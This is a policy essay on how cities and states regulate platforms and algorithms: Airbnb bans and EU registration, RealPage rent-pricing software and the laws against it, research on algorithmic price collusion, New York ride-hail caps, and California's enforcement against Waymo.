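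Airbnb and New York City both use housing figures carelessly. Airbnb says that rents have kept rising since the ban and that vacancy rates haven't changed. Rents would have risen without the ban too, and might have risen faster. The vacancy rate is a poor test because, in a tight market, an apartment returned to long-term renting is occupied within weeks and no longer counts as vacant. The city's 1.4% vacancy rate also comes from a 2023 survey, done before platforms had to check registrations, so it can't show the ban's effect. The city describes tens of thousands of homes as "protected", which counts every listing that disappeared as an apartment saved.

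### Hotel prices and the push to loosen the law

Hotel revenue and prices in New York have risen since the ban. In the first half of 2024, revenue per available room rose more there than in any of the other 25 largest American hotel markets, according to Skift's *Takeaways From NYC's Near-Ban on Airbnb* (2024). Airbnb's *NYC's rules one year later* reports that hotel prices rose by 7.4% in the first year, and its *NYC sees record rents, hotel rates as short-term rental law continues* puts the average at a record $320 a night. *Special interests vs. the public interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2025), a report prepared for Airbnb, also links higher hotel prices to the law.

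All these sources except Skift have an interest in the answer, but the link is credible. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) summarizes a study by Farronato and Fradkin, which found that the gains from home-sharing are concentrated where hotels are short of rooms. New York is such a place. It is less clear how much of the increase is due to the law, because tourism was still recovering from the pandemic and the city had rented many hotel rooms to shelter migrants.

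In March 2026 Airbnb asked New York City to suspend its short-term rental rules for two months around the soccer World Cup, and City Council leaders refused. On November 30 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, proposed a permanent change that would let hosts rent out their main home whenever their lease allows it. *Mamdani's admin shuts down Airbnb CEO's comeback push* (Chu, 2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration rejected the proposal while some hotel rooms cost over $1,000. *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that this price was for a single night in one listing.

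In principle, Chesky's proposal wouldn't take any homes from tenants, because the host would still live there for most of the year. But it is hard to prove that a host does. Among applicants whom the city rejected for failing to correct their application, 74% had not shown that they lived in the home permanently. Some may only have lacked the paperwork, but an owner with five apartments has an incentive to call each one a main home. Stein, Mironova and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Homes, Not Hotels*, a report for the antipoverty group Community Service Society, that allowing rentals without a host present would raise the price of one- and two-family houses, because buyers would pay more for the extra income.

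### The EU's registration numbers

EU rules require less of platforms and give public authorities much more data. Regulation 2024/1028, which has applied since May 20, 2026, does not require cities to register hosts, but any authority that does must offer the procedure online and issue a registration number as soon as a host submits the required information. This includes the address, the type of home, whether it is the host's main residence and how many guests it can sleep. Officials check the information afterwards, and if something is wrong, they can suspend the number and order platforms to remove the listing.

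A platform has to ask hosts whether their home is in an area that requires registration, and collect and display the registration number before it publishes the listing. It must then make reasonable efforts to check a random selection of listings. Unlike in New York, it doesn't have to match every host against the registry before taking a fee, so a false number can stay on a listing until a random check or an official catches it.

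In areas with registration, platforms also report the number of nights and guests for each stay every month, along with the home's address, registration number and web address. Small platforms report every quarter. The data goes to a single national entry point, where the relevant authorities can use it. In 2019, Engelmayer stopped New York from collecting much of the same data.

Wahi (2026), in *1 in 4 Approved NYC Airbnbs Now Operates Illegally*, argues that New York checks hosts only once, whereas the EU can keep comparing bookings with registrations. This is a little unfair to New York, where platforms do report every booking. But unlike the European reports, New York's don't include the number of guests, so they can't reveal that a host who registered a room for two now accepts six. New York's system is probably better at stopping hosts who never registered, and the EU's at finding registered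 hosts who break the conditions.

The regulation lets national and local governments decide whether to limit the number of nights, require a permit or ban short stays in some districts. Their rules must still comply with EU law on services. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a city may require permits for short-term rentals to fight a housing shortage, as long as the requirement is proportionate. The monthly data make some of these limits much easier to enforce. Paris, for example, allows hosts to rent out their main home for up to 90 nights a year. A host who rents for 60 nights on one platform and 60 on another breaks the limit without either company noticing, but the city can add up the nights from both.

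### Barcelona's plan to end tourist flat licenses

Better data do not help a city that objects to rentals it has already licensed. In June 2024 the mayor of Barcelona, Jaume Collboni, announced that the city would not renew the licenses of its 10,101 tourist flats when they expire in November 2028. A 2023 decree by the Catalan government set that date by giving existing licenses in towns with a housing shortage five more years. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the decree in March 2025. A new council could still reverse the city's decision after the 2027 municipal elections.

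Collboni justified the plan by pointing to a 68% rise in rents over ten years. The Barcelona study by Garcia-López, Jofre-Monseny and colleagues found a large effect only in the busiest neighborhoods, which suggests that the plan could reverse just a small part of that rise, even if every tourist flat went back to a long-term tenant.

Fewer flats will return to long-term housing if owners do what New York's did and rent them to students or visiting workers for a month or more at a time. To prevent this, Barcelona would have to regulate those stays as well. The plan's effect will also be hard to measure because Catalonia has capped rents in Barcelona since 2024, and a comparison with other cities would mix the effect of the cap with that of ending the licenses.

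## Banning software that sets rents from competitors' data

Regulators object to how landlords use rent-setting software to arrive at a rent, so their rules have to deal with data and software. The lease doesn't show whether the landlord used the software, because it is an ordinary lease at a rent the landlord was free to charge. For illegal short-term rentals, a city can look for a missing registration number.

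### How the software arrives at a rent

RealPage sells landlords and property managers three pricing products, including AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with the company, these two took clients' pooled records from the programs landlords use to run their buildings, including RealPage's own. Most of these records were *nonpublic competitor data*, meaning rents, occupancy and similar figures that rival firms have not published but share through software.

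In AIRM, one model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building, and two others predict how likely current tenants are to renew. The software uses these forecasts and the number of apartments the landlord wants to fill to recommend a rent for each floor plan, normally every day. The landlord can accept or override the recommendation. A setting called auto-accept puts it into effect without anyone looking at it.

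The government also objected to *guardrails*, which are rules that override the model's result. The software calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' rents. Suppose they are $1,900 and $2,300 for a two-bedroom apartment. A building with many empty units might do best at $1,800, but the software would not recommend less than $1,900. If the model's result was $2,400, however, the software could recommend a rent above the ceiling. The software therefore discouraged landlords with empty apartments from undercutting their neighbors but still let those with full buildings raise rents.

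### Why antitrust law fits badly

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade, so it covers explicit but not tacit collusion. RealPage's customers were somewhere in between, because each had a contract with RealPage but did not need one with another landlord.

The Justice Department treated the contracts with RealPage as the unlawful agreements. It alleged that landlords, by signing, agreed to share sensitive data and align their pricing, and that both they and RealPage knew what the software was for, which they described as a rising tide that raises all ships. It also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategy at RealPage's user meetings, which is much closer to ordinary collusion, and that RealPage was monopolizing the market for this software.

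A landlord's contract with a software supplier is an agreement, but it isn't price-fixing in itself. Unless the government can show that the landlords also agreed with one another, it normally has to prove that the contracts harmed competition in particular local markets. Proving that requires economists and takes years, and the company can argue that its software has benefits. A RealPage lawyer told ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation set off the first tenant lawsuits, that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Prosecutors cited a landlord who began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Without comparing that increase with rents in similar buildings nearby, nobody can tell how much of it would have happened anyway.

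### The federal settlement

The government added six property management companies to its lawsuit in January 2025 and settled with RealPage that November. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The settlement has separate rules for using the software and for training its models. When the software recommends a rent, it may use only the landlord's own data and data available to the general public, with two exceptions. For a new building without two years of records, the software may use another owner's data from a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before September 30, 2024.

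RealPage may still train its models on nonpublic data pooled from landlords if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in effect. It may not train on rents, except in the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Existing models must not distinguish between places smaller than a state, and new ones must not distinguish between places within the country.

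Under the judgment, if the software lets a recommendation go 5% above the ceiling, it must also let one go 5% below the floor, which would be $1,805 in the example, and the landlord has to choose the percentage. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or artificially lower the number of apartments landlords aim to fill. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by 18 months, and officials may inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, or four if the government decides it is no longer needed.

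RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department included no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing, Multifamily Dive reported. Gail Slater, the head of the department's antitrust division, defended it, saying it was as good as anything the government would have won, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, called it "BS" in comments to Common Dreams.

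The settlement's terms are tougher than Stoller suggests. They stop the software from using competitors' current leases to set rents, which was the core of the complaint. But neighboring landlords can still use the same formula, trained on the same pooled records, with the same advertised rents as inputs. A trial would also have decided whether such software violates the Sherman Act, but the settlement leaves that question open for the next supplier. Several states are still suing, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot.

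### What the local and state rules ban

San Francisco's ban took effect in October 2024, a year before the federal settlement. The law firm Morgan Lewis' August 2026 survey, *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws*, lists 14 cities and counties with such rules, including one whose rules start in January 2027. New York and California have statewide laws.

| Rule | Does public data count? | Who is bound | Who may sue | Penalty |
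|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No | Landlords and vendors | The city; tenants and tenant groups, against landlords only | Up to $1,000 per apartment per month of use, plus damages |
| Philadelphia | No | Landlords and vendors | The city; anyone harmed | $2,000 per apartment per day, or three times the damages |
| Seattle | Probably only when mixed with private data | Landlords and vendors | The city; tenants | Up to $7,500 per violation, plus damages |
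| New York State, section 340-b | Yes | Landlords and vendors | The attorney general; anyone harmed | Existing antitrust penalties |
| California, AB 325 | Yes | Anyone who uses or distributes the software, in any industry | Public prosecutors; anyone harmed | Existing antitrust penalties |

The city rules don't require proof of an agreement. The City of San Francisco's *Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited* bans the sale or use of software that runs calculations on nonpublic competitor data to advise a landlord on rents or on leaving apartments vacant. The ban applies regardless of what the landlord knew or intended, and even if the data are anonymous. Reports that publish existing rents in aggregate remain legal if they make no recommendations.

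Under Philadelphia's *Bill No. 240823*, nobody may collect nonpublic information from two or more landlords and recommend rents based on it, or pay for such a service. The ban covers software but isn't limited to it, so a consultant who did the same work by hand could also break the law.

Accounts differ on how Seattle's ban treats public data. The Seattle City Council's *Council passes Councilmember Moore’s legislation to help prevent renter displacement* (2025) describes a ban on using automated analysis of "public/private" housing data to produce inflated rent recommendations. WMFHA, a landlords' association that lobbied for amendments, says in *Seattle Passes Rent Pricing Ordinance* that the final version exempts software that relies only on public information. Both can be right if the ban covers public data only when a service combines it with private data. The association also thinks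 that landlords who use the same program with separate inputs and settings might not be "coordinating", and RealPage would surely argue this in court.

New York kept the language of antitrust law. Its section 340-b, *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (New York State Senate, 2025), applies to software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners, processes them and recommends rents. The law treats knowingly or recklessly following such a recommendation as an unlawful agreement, even if the landlord has never spoken to a competitor. A separate provision applies to anyone who facilitates an agreement not to compete, including by licensing the software. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* that this stops a third party from doing for landlords what the landlords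 could not legally do together.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies more broadly but forbids less. It covers any pricing method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data, public or not, whether the product is an apartment or a hotel room. Using or distributing such a method is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if somebody coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. A landlord who freely adopts the recommended price, with no understanding among the software's customers, is probably safe. But the law makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint needs only to make a conspiracy plausible and doesn't have to rule out independent action.

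These differences affect the legality of the version of RealPage's software that the federal settlement allows, which trains on old private data. Philadelphia exempts information used to train software, so this version is probably legal there. San Francisco has neither that exemption nor one for old data, so the software's legality there is doubtful. New York's definition expressly covers historical data and the training of algorithms, so the state appears to ban software that the Justice Department had just approved. Common Dreams quotes RealPage making this complaint in its lawsuit against the state.

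### What the penalties add up to

If a San Francisco landlord used banned software for a year in a building of 300 apartments, the maximum penalty would be $3.6 million (300 apartments × 12 months × $1,000). If the software raised rents by $70 a month, as the White House estimated, the tenants would have overpaid by $252,000. Under Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month, they would have overpaid by $90,000.

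The penalty is therefore 14 times the overcharge on the higher estimate and 40 times on the lower. A landlord who compares the expected penalty with the gain would break the law only if the chance of paying the full penalty were below 7% (252,000/3,600,000), or 2.5% on the lower estimate. Under New York's law, tenants can usually recover three times their losses, or $756,000 on the higher estimate, so the landlord profits on average if the chance of paying is below a third.

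Philadelphia's penalties could be far higher because the city counts a violation for every apartment on every day. The same building could owe 300 × 365 × $2,000, or $219 million a year, about 870 times the overcharge. A tenant who overpaid $840 in a year could ask for $730,000. A court would probably refuse to make awards that large, and Morgan Lewis advises landlords to consider whether these ordinances are unduly punitive.

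Portland, Oregon, bases damages on the landlord's size. According to the City of Portland, a successful plaintiff gets the greater of actual damages or $300 per violation from an owner of 6 to 15 apartments, and the greater of triple damages or $1,000 per violation from an owner of 16 or more. An earlier draft set damages at $10,000 per lease. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group skeptical of such regulation, objected that this was far more than any tenant could have been overcharged. It predicted nuisance suits that even innocent landlords would settle because defending them would cost more.

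That objection is strong against Philadelphia's formula and weaker against San Francisco's. Tenants can't see what software priced their apartment, so many violations will go unpunished, and landlords would lose little by breaking the law if the penalty only equaled the overcharge. Few tenants would hire a lawyer over $840. A case is worth bringing if the tenant could win $12,000 for a year and the landlord would pay the legal fees. Tenants filed the first cases in the summer of 2026.

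Cities also need less deterrence against landlords than against Airbnb hosts, because a landlord can switch to software that uses only the landlord's own records and keep part of the benefit, while a host who obeys New York's rules loses most of the income from tourists. Most vendors offer such software or are moving to it. The remaining risk for landlords is their past use of rivals' data. Morgan Lewis points out that several bans took effect while companies were still changing their products, so the date on which each building stopped using that data could decide a case.

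### Is a recommended rent speech?

RealPage has fought the bans under the First Amendment, arguing that its recommendations are speech. It sued Berkeley, California, in 2025 after the city passed a ban. The case was dropped on January 14, 2026, before any judge had decided whether the ban was constitutional, and RealPage can't bring the same claim against the city again. Berkeley's ordinance took effect the same month.

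In December 2025, RealPage asked a federal court in Manhattan to block New York's law while the case went on (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). According to Multifamily Dive, Attorney General Letitia James replied in January that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than they could in a competitive market.

On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni granted RealPage an injunction against New York's rent software law. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that Caproni held that RealPage's rent recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. A government may restrict commercial speech if the restriction serves an important goal and fits it reasonably well. Caproni thought New York would probably fail that test, but called the decision a "close call". Law360's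 *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* quotes her as finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win. The state has asked for reconsideration, and RealPage has asked Caproni to stand by her ruling.

The injunction covers the provision on landlords who follow recommendations. This is a little odd, because setting a rent looks more like business conduct than speech. In the Santa Monica case, the Ninth Circuit readily treated processing a booking as conduct. Airbnb arranges a stay, while RealPage only recommends a rent. But an agreement between competitors to charge the same price also consists of words, and the state can clearly ban it.

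Blocking that provision also weakens the provision on vendors, which forbids helping landlords make an agreement not to compete. The blocked provision treated following the software as such an agreement. Without it, New York may have to prove a real understanding among landlords before it can punish a vendor, a requirement the law was meant to remove.

A ban limited to nonpublic data should be easier to defend, because it restricts less advice and is closer to a ban on competitors exchanging secrets. Other courts don't have to follow Caproni, but if they do, the effect could go well beyond housing. Devlin expects trouble for laws on personalized prices. An American version of France's rule on secondary roads might face the same challenge, because a recommended route is hard to distinguish from a recommended rent.

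### Separate algorithms that never share data

The city bans are based on the idea that the harm comes from landlords pooling confidential data. But landlords' programs may be able to keep rents high by tracking publicly advertised rents.

In the earlier example of a landlord with 100 apartments, a $20 increase wasn't profitable because five tenants would leave, two of them for competing buildings. Now suppose those buildings use programs that match any increase within a day. Those two tenants no longer have a reason to move, so only three leave, and the landlord gains 97 × $20, or $1,940, and loses $1,500 on the three empty apartments. Rents rise for everyone, though the landlords haven't shared or agreed to anything.

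Here someone has to program the matching. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software can learn such behavior by itself. They simulated two firms, each with a program that chose one of 15 prices every round based only on what both firms had charged in the previous round. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. They mostly chose the price with the highest estimated profit and occasionally tried a random one.

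With costs of 1, competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs settled on prices in between. Their profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level in the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% of the way in most settings.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and both stayed low for a few rounds before climbing back. This retaliation made the original cut unprofitable, which is how a cartel deters its members from undercutting each other. Nobody had programmed the punishment, and the programs could communicate only through prices. High prices were harder to sustain with more firms, and the profit figure fell to 64% with three and 56% with four.

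The learning took about 850,000 rounds on average, which would be more than 2,300 years for a landlord who changes rents once a day. Firms could train the programs in a simulated market first, but real competitors might behave differently from the simulated ones. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined the algorithm closely in *Artificial Collusion* and concluded that there was no immediate reason for alarm.

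Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, changed how the programs learn. In the original design, a program learns only about the price it has just charged. When they let it also work out what it would have earned at the other prices, prices fell close to the competitive level. So high prices aren't an inevitable result of automated pricing, but the seller chooses the design and has little reason to prefer one that lowers its margins. Researchers have since found that language models can also keep prices high in simulated markets.

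The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. Margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but didn't rise at stations with no competitor nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

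That pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting, which should also help a station with no rivals, or one whose only rival hasn't adopted the software. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted, as it might if the programs needed time to learn. But the researchers inferred which stations had the software and couldn't see which product they used. If two rivals had the same supplier, they would be more like RealPage's customers than Calvano's separate programs. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but only suggestive evidence that independent programs can.

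Rents are probably less exposed to this than petrol prices because apartments are harder to compare than fuel, tenants sign for a year, and most cities have many landlords. The risk is greatest where a few managers control most of the large buildings in a neighborhood.

San Francisco's and Philadelphia's bans don't cover a program that uses only public rents, even if every landlord in the city uses one. AB 325 applies only to a method that two or more businesses share. New York's definition doesn't require the data to be secret, so it could cover a landlord's own program that collects rents from at least two other owners. That breadth makes the law harder to defend as a reasonable restriction on speech, and Caproni blocked the provision that would apply to such a landlord.

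### Whether rents fell

There doesn't appear to be a study yet that shows rents changing after a ban. The oldest ban is only two years old, and most took effect in 2025 or 2026. RealPage and other vendors also changed their products nationwide, so comparing San Francisco with a city that has no ban would show little difference even if the pressure on vendors had lowered rents in both.

The effect may also be too small to see in city averages. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimated rent increase of $25 a month is a little over 1% of the rent on a $2,000 apartment, and it applies only to buildings that used the software. A better test would compare those buildings with others in the same city, before and after the software stopped using rivals' data. Researchers already know which management companies were customers, and the lawsuits are establishing the dates.

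## Capping and ticketing vehicle fleets run by one company

A town that objects to shortcut traffic has to deal with thousands of independent drivers and several navigation companies. If one company directs all the cars, a regulator can deal with that company alone, which already has a record of where each car went. Uber and Lyft have nearly this much control. Their drivers own or rent the cars, but the companies decide which driver is offered each trip and how much the trip pays. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also does the driving.

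### New York limits the number of cars

New York City has long capped the number of yellow taxis, at 13,587 in recent years, but it used to license other cars for hire without a limit. Their number grew from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 in 2018, mostly because of ride-hailing apps. In August 2018 the City Council ordered a one-year halt to new licenses for these cars, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible ones. The Taxi and Limousine Commission, the city agency that issues the licenses, extended the halt in 2019.

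The cap was easy to enforce because the commission only had to stop issuing licenses, and the apps may not send trips to an unlicensed car. But it froze the fleet near its largest size and did not control where the cars went. It also made existing licenses valuable, since a new driver had to rent a car from a license holder. When the commission reopened licensing for electric cars in October 2023, a drivers' organization sued, and a judge stopped the applications within weeks.

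### The limit on empty cars

In August 2019, the commission adopted a rule to limit the time ride-hailing cars spent without passengers. Cars in the busiest part of Manhattan were empty about 41% of the time. The rule would have required each large company to reduce that figure to 31% during busy hours south of 96th Street by August 2020.

Suppose a company's cars spend 100 hours in the area, 41 of them empty. The company could lower the empty share to 31% by keeping the same 59 hours of rides and cutting empty time to about 27 hours, which would reduce the total to about 86 hours. But it could also keep all 41 empty hours and sell more rides. With 91 hours of rides, the empty share is again 31%, but the cars spend 132 hours in the area. A limit on the empty share therefore doesn't limit traffic unless something else limits the number of rides.

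Uber sued, and in December 2019 Justice Lyle Frank of the state's Supreme Court in Manhattan annulled the rule as "arbitrary and capricious", the phrase New York courts use when an agency has no sound reason for what it did. An agency that sets an exact percentage must justify that number, which is harder than justifying a halt to new licenses.

### The pay formula and the lockouts

The commission had more success with a minimum wage for drivers, in force since February 2019. The minimum pay for a trip is

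($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) / utilization rate

where the *utilization rate* is the share of drivers' working time that they spend with a passenger. The commission set it at 58% for Uber and Lyft at the start. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes therefore paid at least $23.

Dividing by the utilization rate pays drivers for their waiting time. A driver who is busy for 58% of an hour has 34.8 minutes with passengers, paid at $0.287/0.58 per minute, and earns $17.22 after expenses. If drivers are busy less often, the commission can lower the utilization rate, which makes each trip cost the company more. This gives companies a reason to keep down the number of idle drivers, which was also the aim of the limit on empty cars.

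A company can raise the utilization rate by finding more passengers, or by keeping drivers off the app when there are few. Lyft began to lock drivers out at slow times in June 2019, and Uber followed that September. Time spent locked out doesn't count as working time in the formula, so it doesn't lower the rate. If the rate rose from 58% to 65%, the minimum for the $23 trip would fall to $20.53.

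The rule applied to the companies, but it affected drivers because the companies responded by locking them out of the apps. Drivers' pay for each hour on the app held up, but they could no longer choose their hours. Some of the empty cars may have stayed on the street, because a driver who expects to log back on in 20 minutes has little reason to go home. Lockouts returned on a large scale in 2024, and in June 2025 the commission voted to require 72 hours' notice of them. The commission might have avoided much of this by counting the time of drivers who tried to log on and couldn't, but the companies would then have had to pay for however many drivers turned up, unless they could also stop hiring.

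### Why a traffic ticket needs a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. In California, police ticket the driver for a moving violation, and the driver pays the fine and can lose their license after enough violations. A parking ticket goes to the car's owner, so it works without a driver. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, and in November 2026 a Waymo was driving around the city with a parking ticket still on its windshield, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

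In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 1777 to close what a state spokesperson quoted in the Miami Herald described as a gap in how moving violations are handled. The law lets police issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*, which identifies the alleged violation, its time and place, and the car's license plate (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 38752*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has used the procedure in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) since July 1, 2026. The officer can tell the company's remote operator about the notice, and leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.

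The notice carries no fine. The law's author, Phil Ting, expected that with enough notices, the DMV could track how safely a company drives and adjust its permit, according to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024). The Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that it is unclear what the DMV will do with a notice, and that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to report its own violations. A company that fails to report can lose its permit, but only if someone discovers the failure. Having the police send copies directly to the DMV would fix the reporting problem at almost no cost.

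The DMV also can't simply copy the rule that people lose their license after a set number of violations, because a large fleet will collect more notices than one driver. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, about what 4,500 people drive in a year at 13,500 miles each. The useful figure is notices per million miles, which the DMV could publish because it now collects the mileage.

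### What the regulator can do with a permit

Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which was too drastic for most problems. In August 2023, when cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, blocked emergency crews and got stuck at intersections, the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again.

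An earlier version of AB 1777 would have let the California DMV restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars may drive, according to an Assembly Transportation Committee analysis. The DMV instead gave itself similar powers in its own rules, which now let it limit a fleet's size, location or speed when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company gets the restriction lifted by sending data that show it has fixed the problem.

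On November 11, 2026, the DMV used these powers to bar Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction zone and that there had been no collision.

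This was a product fault by the test of imagining the software with a single user, because even one car in a construction zone is wrong. But every Waymo has, in effect, the same driver, so they all had the fault at once. In April 2026 the company's cars had already driven past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times in nine days, and its safety committee restricted freeway driving until it had a fix, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, then stopped them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well after the Californian order. A state that can order only local changes may get national ones because the software is the same, but only while the company sees the problem as a shared one.

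### Arizona and Texas

Arizona lets police cite the company that operates the car. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the car's operator under traffic law, so police can issue the owner an ordinary ticket. A ticket is simpler than California's notice and carries a fine, though the fine probably doesn't matter much to a company of Waymo's size.

In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after the company had changed its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but it could not require this because Texas forbids its cities to regulate driverless cars. Waymo declined, though it issued a recall in December to correct the software. The citations seem to have been more useful for counting violations than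 for punishing the company, much as Ting hoped California's notices would be.

### What residents complain about, and what a town can do

The complaints are often about cars that are driving lawfully. In 2021, residents of a dead-end block of 15th Avenue in San Francisco reported that up to 50 Waymos a day were turning around there. Waymo explained that its cars were obeying signs that discouraged through traffic on nearby Lake Street. One car turning around is no problem, but a fleet that follows signs more faithfully than people do caused a small aggregate harm. In August 2024, Waymos returning to a parking lot in the same city honked at each other as they parked at four in the morning. Waymo had added a feature that made its cars honk at a car reversing toward them, and it changed the software after the neighbors' complaints reached the news.

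Noise at a depot is one of the few things a town can regulate directly, because depots occupy land. Santa Monica ordered Waymo in late 2025 to stop overnight charging at two sites after neighbors complained about beeping and lights, and the dispute went to court that December. A Californian town has much less power over cars on the street. It can put up turn bans and other signs that apply to everyone, write parking tickets and have its police issue notices. But the DMV decides whether the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. San Francisco's transportation authority asked the commission in January 2023 to refuse Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city, citing 911 calls about cars stopped in traffic for minutes to hours. The commission approved the request that August.

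Local governments keep asking for more control over driverless cars. San Diego's council voted unanimously in September 2026 to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how the cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a rally the next month at which local officials joined Uber and Lyft drivers in the same demand. The drivers compete with Waymo for passengers. That doesn't make the officials' argument wrong, but a power to refuse driverless cars could end up protecting drivers' jobs in the name of safety.

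The best argument for local control is that a whole fleet can fail at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut switched off many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. That is sensible for one car, but during the blackout the requests piled up. According to the committee's paper, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. Waymo has since updated its software to handle blackouts better.

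Companies now have to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also name an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out of it. Officials may do this only in an emergency, so they can't use it to stop nightly traffic on a quiet street. The law also did not require companies to send anyone to move a stranded car, which Conklin (2026) complained about on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. In July, San Francisco's firefighters and police were still reporting blocked routes, and a city supervisor proposed fines (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

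The state took up the idea in a law signed on September 30, 2026, the text of which is in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). When the law takes effect in July 2028, companies will have to send a technician at once if a car is stuck or an emergency official asks for one. If shared software or communications disable a substantial number of cars in a town, the company must immediately tell the town where they are. Cities and counties will be able to sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to do this, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official has requested a technician.

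These penalties are small. If all 31 calls during the blackout had been about different cars and each had drawn the higher penalty, Waymo would have owed $310,000. It was providing more than a million rides a month in California, so that is about 30 cents a ride for one month. A company might well pay that rather than keep enough technicians on call for a rare blackout. The law also requires reports on response times, which are probably more useful to a city than the penalties because the DMV can act on them.

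### Limiting the number of cars, their use, or charging for trips

A regulator can cap the number of cars quickly, before it knows how much harm each car does. New York's cap took effect within days of the mayor's signature and stayed in place for years. A cap also limits the damage from a software failure, since a fleet half the size leaves half as many cars stuck in the road. But it treats a car in Queens at midnight the same as one in Midtown at noon, and it protects whoever already has a license. California's DMV can cut a driverless fleet only for safety reasons, so a city that has too many cars would need a new state law.

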